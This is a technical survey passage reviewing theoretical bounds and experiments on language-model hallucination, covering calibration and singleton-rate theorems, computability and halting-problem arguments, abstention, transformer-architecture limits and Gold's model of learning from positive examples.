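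The model in the theorem also receives no prompt, and prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If every prompt were a complete document, the model could always be correct by adding nothing, but a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true continuation. Kalai and colleagues extended the analysis to prompts and abstention in 2025.

Finally, the theory defines a true statement as one with positive probability under p. A model trained on text drawn from Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, whenever it produces a statement with zero probability under the distribution behind Wikipedia, even if the statement is correct. Kalai and Vempala mention a related difficulty with overlapping facts. If Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some point, but the theory treats these as unrelated statements. Any model that can draw simple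 inferences will produce new statements that are true, and the theorem does not allow for them.

### Innovation instead of calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the same framework, a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration only if it also stops saying anything new. They define innovation as g(U), the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The framework assumes that the training data contain only facts, so every hallucination is an innovation. Conversely, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates.

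Let K be the largest number of facts that any world can contain and |U| the number of unseen statements. Das and Srivastava assume that K is small compared with the whole list and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They do not assume that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

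Suppose there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements. If a model makes new statements 20% of the time, then with 95% probability at least 19.9996% of its output is false. Each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, which here is one in a million, so on average at most that share of the new statements is true.

Their other bound offers more certainty in exchange for a much lower rate. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|,

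g(H) ≥ g(U)/(K + 1)

The proof considers how the model divides g(U) among new statements. If none receives more than 1/(K + 1) of g(U), then K true statements receive at most K/(K + 1) of it, and at least 1/(K + 1) goes to falsehoods. If one statement receives more than 1/(K + 1), it is almost certainly false and is enough by itself to meet that minimum. With a million facts, the proof guarantees about one hallucination in five million outputs for the model above, which is good evidence that the rate is above zero but very weak evidence of how high it is.

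The advantage of both bounds shows when the training set is large. Without the assumption of equal expected probabilities, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes

g(H) ≥ p(U) − miscalibration − K(n + 1)/(δ|U|)

The final term grows with n. With a million facts, a trillion unseen statements and δ = 0.05, it reaches 1 at about 50,000 documents, after which the bound guarantees nothing. Das and Srivastava's bounds contain no n, so they give no reason to expect that a large enough training set would eliminate hallucination in their setting. More data can still help by making the model less likely to say anything new, which lowers g(U), but it can't make the new statements more likely to be true.

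They also convert their first bound back into a statement about missing mass, and the result is much weaker:

g(H) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − 1/(δ|U|) − miscalibration

With a million facts and a missing mass of 0.20, the first term is 0.0000002, and any realistic amount of miscalibration removes the guarantee. So the bound recovers Kalai and Vempala's conclusion under weaker assumptions only in principle.

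Explaining hallucination by innovation comes close to restating the assumptions. If nearly all unseen statements are false and the model cannot tell which, then whatever it adds must be mostly false. The idea is still useful to developers because they can measure innovation by checking outputs against the training data, whereas they have to estimate missing mass and miscalibration indirectly. It also applies to a system that looks things up, if the documents it can search count as part of its data.

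The experiments provide less evidence than they seem to. Das and Srivastava trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous few, on 2,350 customer reviews. Innovation closely tracked the hallucination rate, as judged by people and by four language models. But the judges assessed only whether a text was, or could be, a review. A fluent review of a restaurant that doesn't exist would pass, so the hallucination rate reflected gibberish more than false claims.

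### No free lunch

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, had already shown that hallucination is in a sense inevitable, without assuming calibration. Their learner sees n true examples and then must choose a model from a fixed set. The learner can fail badly even if the set contains only two models and one of them never hallucinates.

In the construction, the statements are the numbers from 0 to 1. One model picks numbers evenly from the lower half, and the other from the upper half. In one kind of world, every number in the lower half is a fact, but only finitely many scattered numbers in the upper half are facts. In the other kind, the halves are reversed. Training examples come equally from both halves, and the scattered facts are so numerous, far more than 2n², that the sample probably contains no repeats. Without repeats, the data look the same in both kinds of world.

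The learner therefore can't tell which model to choose. For any method of choosing, there is a world in which it picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and the wrong model hallucinates with probability 1. More data don't help, because for any number of examples n there is a world with enough scattered facts to cause the same failure. The examples are again misleading because each appears only once, but this result assumes nothing about calibration.

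However, this result depends heavily on limiting which distributions the learner can output. A learner that is free to output any distribution can copy its training examples and never hallucinate. Real networks are limited to the distributions that their parameters can express, but that set is enormous and includes models that memorise a great deal of their data. Wu and colleagues prove that truthful data aren't always enough to prevent hallucination, but they don't predict how often a real language model will be wrong.

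Their positive result is more informative. Suppose the learner knows in advance that the set of facts belongs to some class of possible sets. The VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of complexity, is the largest number of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false. If this dimension is a finite number d, a learner that is free to output any distribution can keep its hallucination rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples of order

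(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

It does so without copying, and its output is at least as varied as the training distribution by any measure of information. The method keeps every set of facts consistent with the examples, then picks the most informative distribution that puts less than ε of its probability outside each of these sets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't computationally efficient. It also fails if the learner must choose from a given list and the examples are uninformative, for instance if they all repeat one fact that every candidate set contains.

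The VC dimension, d, makes precise the difference between systematic and arbitrary facts. If the facts are all the numbers above some unknown threshold, d is 1, however many numbers there are. If they are the birthdays of N people, d is N, because if we pick one possible date for each person, any combination of those dates could be correct. The number of examples in the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of people, so the learner has to be given the birthdays more or less one by one.

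## 2025–2026: Testing the prediction about rare facts

An experimenter can change two quantities in Kalai and Vempala's bound, the singleton rate and the model's miscalibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, changed each and counted the false statements that followed. The journal PNAS published their paper in February 2026.

### Film facts

Their first models were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. A fact was a row of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. To control repetition, Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, then drew 10,000 training examples from the enlarged collection. The number of copies, x, followed a Pareto distribution, whose density is

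f(x) = γ/x^(γ+1) for x ≥ 1

With a small γ, a few facts have very many copies and make up most of the sample, so few of the examples are singletons. With a large γ, all facts have similar numbers of copies, and most facts in the sample appear only once. Each trained model then generated 10,000 rows, and any row that wasn't a true film fact counted as a hallucination.

As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. That is only half of what the theorem requires of a perfectly calibrated model. Leaving out the small terms, the bound can be rearranged as

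miscalibration ≥ singleton rate − hallucination rate

At a singleton rate of 100%, miscalibration must therefore be at least about 50%, or 45% after allowing for a sample of 10,000. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, so the results are compatible with the bound. But a slope of one quarter would also have been compatible if miscalibration had been higher. They considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating its coefficients, but these "fluctuate significantly" with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore tested only whether the three quantities move together in the expected way.

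The bigram model predicts each word from only the previous one, which could also explain part of the rise. After writing "drama", it has no information about which film it is describing, so it adds the year of any drama in its training data. Raising γ increases the number of different films along with the singleton rate, and more films mean more chances to confuse one with another.

### Repeating examples on purpose

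According to the bound, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns gave some training examples extra weight. In some cases, repeating 312 film facts, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate. Repeating every example had no effect, because all the probabilities returned to their starting values.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers (two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2) on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography included a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

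The best-known result comes from the smallest model, T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating 5% of the examples ten times, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They measured accuracy separately, with prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Accuracy stayed near its existing level after repetition began, whereas it kept improving slowly in a model trained without repetition.

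The effect was much weaker in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current assistants. Late repetition made GPT-2 hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. This is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but not necessarily the actual rate.

Miao and Kearns state in their introduction that repetition significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations. However, the significance test they present compares patterns of miscalibration before and after repetition, so it shows that the model's confidence shifted but not that it made fewer false statements.

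It is also unclear what repetition changed. If a random 5% of the examples appear ten times each, the singleton rate in the data the model sees falls from about 28% to about 18%, although Miao and Kearns describe repetition as adding miscalibration at a fixed singleton rate. They also warn that a model may tend to produce the repeated facts whenever it generates freely. That would lower its hallucination rate in the same way as Kalai and Vempala's model that mostly outputs "yay", without making it more reliable about people whose facts were not repeated.

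The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", who are evidently Kalai and Vempala. They were well placed to check how the experiments used their theorem, but they had an interest in the outcome. In their own 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that follow-up experiments "largely corroborate" the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration. The experiments do support the direction of the effect, but not its size.

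### Singletons and discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that new truths and hallucinations both come from statements that a model hasn't seen. If so, training on more singletons should produce more discoveries as well as more hallucinations. Their experiments are better controlled than the film study. Besides the test on new materials, they ran one on DNA, and they fine-tuned both Google's gemma-3-12b-it and gpt-oss-20b. The training sets had singleton rates from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points.

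In the materials task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the composition hidden, and had to name the exact material. In the DNA task, it had to propose a single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. A DNA sequence counted as a singleton if no other training example overlapped with it by more than 150 letters.

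Discoveries increased steadily with the singleton rate in both tasks and both models. Letting gpt-oss-20b reason for longer on the materials task raised the totals, but the trend remained.

The researchers also checked whether the cause was simply greater variety in the training data. They built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements, and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, which rules out the number of combinations as the explanation. However, the other combinations also appeared more often, rising from two examples each at a singleton rate of zero to six each for the 1,000 that weren't singletons at 40%.

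Another experiment tested the role of calibration. The researchers derived a lower limit on discovery to go with their upper one:

expected discovery ≥ α(1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms)

Here α is the lowest probability of being true among the plausible candidates, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside those candidates. If miscalibration grows as fast as the singleton rate, the bracket stops growing and the trend should disappear. When gpt-oss-20b was trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one, calibration error did rise with the singleton rate, and discoveries stayed roughly flat.

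This is good evidence that singletons and calibration jointly affect how often a model produces something new and true. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, which the researchers tracked mainly in one model on one task. Like Miao and Kearns, they controlled only the fine-tuning data, not the far larger body of text the models had first learned from.

### Frequency in real training data

Researchers studying real training data have mostly asked whether models know common facts better than rare ones. Two papers from 2023 showed that they do: *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, and *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Alex Mallen and colleagues. Uzunoglu and colleagues summarise this work as showing that recall drops substantially for rare facts and that the gap persists in larger models.

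More recent studies use models whose developers publish the training text, so anyone can count how often a fact appears in it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They measured how often a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" appears by counting the documents that mention both France and Paris. The probability of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93.

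They also looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. Always predicting success would do almost as well, because the model got about 80% of the English questions right. Frequency predicts average recall across many facts well, but it is much less reliable for predicting whether the model knows a particular fact.

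*LMEnt* (2025) supports the general pattern. Its models, trained on English Wikipedia, answered 7.4% of factual questions correctly overall but 66% of those about entities that often appear together.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at names that appear exactly once. They gave OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on names seen once rose from 54% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 68% in the 32-billion-parameter one, while accuracy on the most frequent names rose from 87% to 92%. The researchers searched for exact strings, so some of these "singletons" may have appeared elsewhere under another name.

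None of this directly tests Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which is about facts that never appear in the training data. The theorem uses singletons only to estimate the number of these missing facts. A calibrated model that remembered every singleton perfectly would still have to hallucinate at about the predicted rate. Poor recall of facts that a model has seen needs a separate explanation.

### The puzzle of invented references

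Invented references are the hardest case for the singleton account because few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes.

Models still invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time.

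These figures may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages were originally published with an invented reference, and for some of them there may be no suitable paper to find. The models weren't repeating those invented references, however, since the titles they gave bore little resemblance to the published ones.

Frequency does affect the accuracy of references, but at counts far above one. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of citations. It improved most steeply at around 90 citations, and references became nearly perfect at around 1,250. However, the model also mixed up similar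 titles by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow and produced a paper that doesn't exist, even though the closest real one had 19,612 citations.

These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and a small sample, and because citations are only a proxy for appearances in the training data. They also leave out the worst failures, the 17 invented papers, which have no citation count. The model may often have copied the publication year from the prompt, which contained a sample entry dated 2023. The four faulty references that Niimi sets beside the real records all carry that year. Copying could therefore explain why the accuracy of the years was unrelated to citations, which Niimi takes as evidence that the model had barely learned them. Topaz and colleagues found the year correct in 95.8% of references to real papers with a working identifier.

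The singleton account can explain part of this if a reference counts as several facts. In the same group of references, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was correct in 97.1% but the list of authors in only 51.7%. The model usually named the first author correctly and invented the others. Outside reference lists, people often write only the first author's name followed by "et al.", so a full list of authors is rarer in the training data than the title. This doesn't explain why models invent titles.

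Limited capacity, which Kalai and Vempala already suspected, is a more natural explanation for those. Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network is less reliable than a simple database of titles built from the same training data. In the Topaz study, the share of responses that named a real paper with a working identifier rose from 0.9% in the smallest Qwen3 model (8 billion parameters) to 12.9% in the largest (235 billion). Models also favour well-known papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which assistants filled in missing references from machine-learning papers. The real papers they named had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the correct papers did.

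Post-training may make the problem worse. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models from 2026 cite far more than those from 2025, and so produce more invented references per response. The researchers conjecture, but didn't test, that developers trained the newer models to search the web and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool. If so, the number of invented references depends partly on a habit unrelated to how often a paper appeared in the training data.

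### What a decisive test must measure

A test of the theorem on real text would need five measurements for a single type of fact, such as birthdays:

1. The singleton rate in the pretraining data, counting a fact as the same fact however it is worded and in whatever language.
2. The missing mass, measured directly as the share of facts in newly sampled text that the training data lack. This would show whether the Good–Turing estimate survives the removal of duplicates.
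3. The share of the base model's statements that are absent from the training data, which Das and Srivastava call innovation.
4. The share of those new statements that are false, checked against a source more complete than the training data.
5. Miscalibration over facts, rather than over words or multiple-choice letters.

The fifth is the hardest. Miao and Kearns propose a substitute that needs only the training data and the model. They group statements by the probability the model gives them, then compare each group's share of the training data, p̂_B, with its share of the model's output, g_B:

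D = Σ p̂_B log(p̂_B/g_B)

In their version of the bound, √(D/2) replaces miscalibration, with a further allowance for sampling error. A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, but its output matches the data exactly, so D is zero and the formula implies that it hallucinates at about the singleton rate. The comparison therefore has to use text that the model wasn't trained on. The same applies to a simpler check that Kalai and colleagues recommend, which compares how often real and generated texts exceed a single probability threshold.

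Researchers could attempt all five measurements on OLMo, because the model and its training text are public. They would also need to train versions of different sizes on the same data. If larger models hallucinated much less while the singleton rate and miscalibration stayed the same, limited capacity would explain the difference. If size made little difference and the hallucination rate stayed close to the singleton rate minus miscalibration, missing facts would explain most of the errors.

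## 2024: Questions that no computable model can always answer

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound depends on the training data, so better data could in principle lower it. In early 2024, Xu and colleagues proved a limit that no data could remove. For any method of training a language model, there is some set of correct answers that the model never fully learns, however many examples it sees.

### A truth built to contradict every model

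A function is computable if a program can work out its output for every input in a finite number of steps. A trained language model that always gives the same answer to the same question is a computable function from questions to answers. Xu and colleagues' proof uses only this property of the model, so it covers every architecture and training method. They train the model on questions paired with answers from a ground-truth function, f.

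The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with any collection of models that a program can list, such as all those that run within a polynomial time limit. Each model has many states: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on. Put every state of every model into one list, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and every possible question into another, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If the answers are numbers, the start of the table might look like this:

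| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **4** | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| h₁ | 2 | **7** | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 4 | 3 | **0** | 5 |
| h₃ | 4 | 7 | 9 | **1** |
| truth f | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, so state h₀ is wrong about s₀, h₁ is wrong about s₁, and no state on the list agrees with f about every question. A program can compute f. To find the correct answer to s₁₀₀, it runs h₁₀₀ on that question and adds 1.

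The construction avoids circularity, even though the models learn from f and f depends on the models. A state trained on j examples never comes earlier than position j in the list, so the construction has already fixed all the answers the state learned from by the time it uses that state's answer.

A small change to the definition of f makes every state wrong about infinitely many questions. f(sᵢ) now differs from the answers that all the states from h₀ to hᵢ give to sᵢ, which is always possible because there are infinitely many answers to choose from. State hₖ is then wrong about sₖ and every later question. The states of a single model also form a list, so the result holds for any computable model.

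Since f is computable, some program answers every question in this world correctly, but that program isn't on the list. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues go further and describe a single truth that every computable model gets wrong infinitely often. That truth can't be computable, since a program that computed it would be a model that made no errors.

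### When "I don't know" is an error

In the construction, "I don't know" is a string like any other. If h₂ declines to answer s₂, f assigns some other answer to s₂, and h₂ counts as hallucinating. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu compares this to a hostile tester who asks for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester insists on 3. Once the model learns to say 3, the tester insists on 4, and eventually rejects "I don't know" as well.

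Xu and colleagues write in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, which conflicts with their stricter formal definition. A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If a model gives a definite answer to a question outside its training data, some possible truth would make that answer wrong. This is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to people.

The weakest step is from the formal world to the real one. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in reality because the formal world is part of it. However, they show only that a given model would fail to match some conceivable set of correct answers. The actual answers to people's questions don't depend on what a model says, so the proof gives no reason to think the model would fail to match them.

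### Limits on computing time

Xu and colleagues also list more natural tasks that models with limited computing time can't always do. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n made from the letters a and b, so a model whose running time grows only as a polynomial in n can't list them all once n is large enough. It takes even longer, in the worst case, to decide whether a statement is true in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but not multiplication. Other tasks on the list, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, are impossible for polynomial-time models only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

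They tested the string task on five models between December 2023 and May 2024, with three attempts each. Llama 2 succeeded up to length 2, GPT-3.5 up to length 5 and two versions of GPT-4 up to length 6. None succeeded at length 7. But a complete answer at that length has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, which these models could easily write, so the task's exponential growth can't explain the failure.

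In a second test, the models received an ordered list of binary numbers in an unfamiliar notation and had to work out how other pairs compared. All five failed every version. When a question involved a number outside the list, the researchers accepted "unknown" as an answer, which made the test more lenient than the theorem. The most telling task was returning the fifth character of a string, which Xu and colleagues chose because a model can provably learn it. All five failed it on strings of 256 characters or more. These experiments show that models in 2024 made mistakes on tasks well within their theoretical limits, so the limits did not cause those mistakes.

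### Gödel and the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This halting problem is a better example than the diagonal table, because nobody designed its answers to contradict a particular model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a short proof that any computable model that must answer yes or no is wrong about infinitely many cases of the halting problem. If it were wrong about only 1,000, a program could solve the halting problem by storing the correct answers to those in a table and consulting the model about all the others, which would contradict Turing's proof.

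Mohsin and colleagues overstate the theorem when they add that the same impossibility applies to everyday questions such as "Will this loop terminate?" The theorem shows that no single method works for all programs, which doesn't prevent a model from being right about the loops that programmers actually ask about.

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla make the broadest claim of this kind in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024). They argue that every stage of a language model's process, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, and that no change of architecture, data or fact-checking can prevent this. They appeal to the halting problem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument as saying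 that a model can't verify its answers because its training data are incomplete, and can't detect its own hallucinations because that would require solving the halting problem.

Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, in which one derives statements from axioms by fixed rules. If such a system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, then there is a statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. Adding that statement as an axiom doesn't help, because there will be another such statement for the larger system.

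Training data that lacks someone's birthday is incomplete only in the everyday sense, and adding one line fills the gap. A program that looks up names in a file of a million birthdays always stops, never contradicts the file, and can report that a name is missing. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't explain false birthdays or the examples that Banerjee and colleagues give, such as a model that reports a patient's blood sugar as 150 mg/dL instead of 120, or that dates Neil Armstrong's moonwalk to 1959. These questions have answers that can be looked up. Undecidability results also don't give probabilities, so they can't by themselves show that each stage has some chance of failing.

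The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) argues that because of the halting problem, a model can't determine in advance when to stop generating text, which makes logical errors more likely. In practice, developers set a maximum length, so generation always stops, and anyone can find out when by running the model.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model makes infinitely many errors but deny that this matters in practice. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, yet people encounter one only about once in a million questions.

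They define the probability of hallucination as

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F(S))

where S is a question drawn at random and F(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it. Allowing several acceptable answers removes some of the difficulty with undecidable questions. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics, and a model can answer by saying exactly that.

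Their theorem states that there is a training method that works for any truth F. For any ε and δ greater than zero, there is a number of training examples beyond which HP is less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions people will later ask, and that every training answer is acceptable. The number of examples needed depends on that distribution, and knowing it in advance requires knowing roughly how rare long questions are. The theorem assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, and F doesn't have to be computable.

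The method in the proof memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. For a suitably large length limit, few questions are longer, and enough training data will cover nearly all the shorter questions that people are likely to ask, so the remaining questions have little total probability.

The guarantee requires more examples than there are possible strings, and with 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷¹ possible strings of 50 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth with string length without further assumptions. With too few examples, any method will be wrong at least half of the time on average for some combination of truth and question distribution. They stress that real models need far less data because language has structure, which their theorem deliberately ignores.

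The reply correctly rejects the step from "infinitely many errors" to "frequent errors". Its conclusion that practical failures come from the data or the algorithm is true but not very informative. The memoriser fails only on questions it hasn't seen, so its error rate is at most the missing mass, measured here over questions instead of facts. The guarantee covers a stranger's birthday only once the training data includes the answer.

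### What abstention costs

In its announcement of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI replied that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It added that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible for anyone to answer. A model does not need to be very capable to recognise its limits. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas one with some Māori has to judge how likely its answer is to be correct.

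*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) argues that a model facing the halting problem must either guess or refuse, and treats both as leading to hallucination. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) starts from a similar point but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that an AI that reasons consistently and never answers incorrectly must be able to say "I don't know".

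Even if abstaining doesn't count as an error, computability also limits how much a model can safely answer, as Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. Consider questions of the form "If this program receives its own text as input, does it print 0?" No computable model can always respond to these questions, answering "yes" whenever the program prints 0 and "no" whenever it prints 1, even if it may abstain in all other cases. If some model F could, we could write a program P that runs F on the question about whatever text P receives, then prints 1 if F answers "yes" and 0 otherwise. Suppose P receives its own text. If F answers "yes", P prints 1, so F should have answered "no". If F answers "no" or abstains, P prints 0, so F should have answered "yes".

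The same holds in mathematics. No computable model can answer "yes" to every statement provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program could search through all proofs and answer correctly whenever it found one that settled the statement. But on an undecidable statement, which can be neither proved nor refuted, it would search forever, and no computable rule can always tell it when to give up without missing a proof.

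Imamura notes that the obstacle disappears for some theories, including Presburger arithmetic, where an algorithm can settle every question given enough time. It also disappears for any finite list of facts, such as people's birthdays. His result supports OpenAI's claim that a model can avoid false statements, but shows that in some fields such a model must leave answerable questions unanswered.

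### The open world

Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal argument but still believes that hallucination is inevitable. He argues that an intelligent system has finite experience but faces unlimited time, space and tasks, so past regularities may fail. Xu calls this condition the open world. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning because food has always come, until the day the farmer kills it. Xu uses "closed world" to mean a world whose future resembles the training data. This meaning is unrelated to the closed-world assumption in logic.

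He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, where it extends them wrongly to a new case. More training can correct false memorisation, but he argues that false generalisation is inevitable, because several generalisations can fit the same data and nothing in the data shows which one will hold. A second model that checks the answers also has to generalise, so it can fail in the same way. He also does not accept "I don't know" as a general cure, because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if that calculation was not in its training data.

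This is a good objection to a model that only repeats what it has stored, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of hallucination. A model can use a rule to add numbers and still decline to name a stranger's birthday, which it has no rule for working out. Being able to add doesn't require it to invent birthdays. Xu's argument also relies on the possibility that the world will change, yet he classes errors caused by such changes as outdated knowledge instead of hallucination. And since his argument gives no error rate, it is compatible with a model that errs once a day or once a century.

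### Limits of the transformer

Diagonalisation applies to every possible program, but other researchers have looked for limits specific to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, begin with a prompt stating that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771. When asked for the father's birthday, a model gave the wrong date. Both facts were in the prompt, so this is a failure of faithfulness, which Kalai and Vempala's theory does not explain.

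The task combines two functions, father-of and birthday-of. A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, several attention heads let a token collect information from other tokens as a weighted average. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer can't reliably combine two functions with large enough domains.

Their proof involves three imaginary people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows every mother's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother, Helen. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can send the name "Helen". Faye doesn't know that the question concerns Helen, so she has to send her whole list. With n mothers and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits.

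In a single attention layer, the sentences about professions are in Faye's position. They reach the token "John" only as sums: for each head, d numbers and one further total, each with p bits of precision. With H heads, that makes H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log₂ n, some different lists of professions produce identical sums, and the layer can't tell them apart. For random functions and questions, its error rate is at least

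(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number receives 66,048 bits, enough for about 5,300 mothers. With 10,000 mothers, the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time.

The Chopin prompt contained two facts, far too few for the theorem to apply. Real models also have many layers, so one layer can find the mother and a later layer can find her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't hold for multiple layers, though they suspect that the weakness remains. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism that overcomes such limits, so they aren't essential to attention either.

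Step-by-step reasoning helps for the same reason that extra layers do. Once a model has written "John's mother is Helen", it only has to look up Helen. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps for long chains of such lookups. The chain in their proof has about that many links, so the result mainly shows that the layer can't skip steps.

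Peng and colleagues have a separate argument for models with many layers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can process a prompt of N tokens using an amount of memory that grows only as log N. Several problems that involve long chains of deduction, including deciding whether a series of permitted moves leads from one state to another, need more memory than this if L ≠ NL, an unproven but widely accepted conjecture. Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings" because they apply only to problems beyond some unknown size.

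They suggest this helps explain why models fail at multiplying long numbers, which they treat as an example of evaluating a circuit. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is hard in this sense, but multiplication is an easy special case that needs only logarithmic memory, so their theorem doesn't explain those errors. The memory limit also applies only when the model answers immediately. If it writes out its working, the text serves as additional memory and the argument no longer holds.

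Running code can help a language model, because a short program can list all 128 strings of length 7 or multiply long numbers without error. In their tests, Xu and colleagues told the models not to answer with a script. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to models that use tools, because these receive information about the truth from outside the training examples. This exemption is fair for a search engine, which can supply a birthday missing from the training examples. But a calculator or code interpreter is also a program, so the diagonal argument applies to the model and the tool together. By Turing's theorem, the combination still can't solve the halting problem.

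## 2024: The conflict between validity and completeness

Training text consists mostly of things that people meant to say, and very little of it is labeled "false" or "not English". A model therefore has to learn which text is valid almost entirely from valid examples. In 1967 Mark Gold published a mathematical model of this problem, and theorists returned to it in 2024 to ask whether a language model can be complete and still always produce valid text.

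### Learning from valid examples alone

In Gold's model, a language is any set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which the learner also has. The adversary reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner guesses which language K is, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

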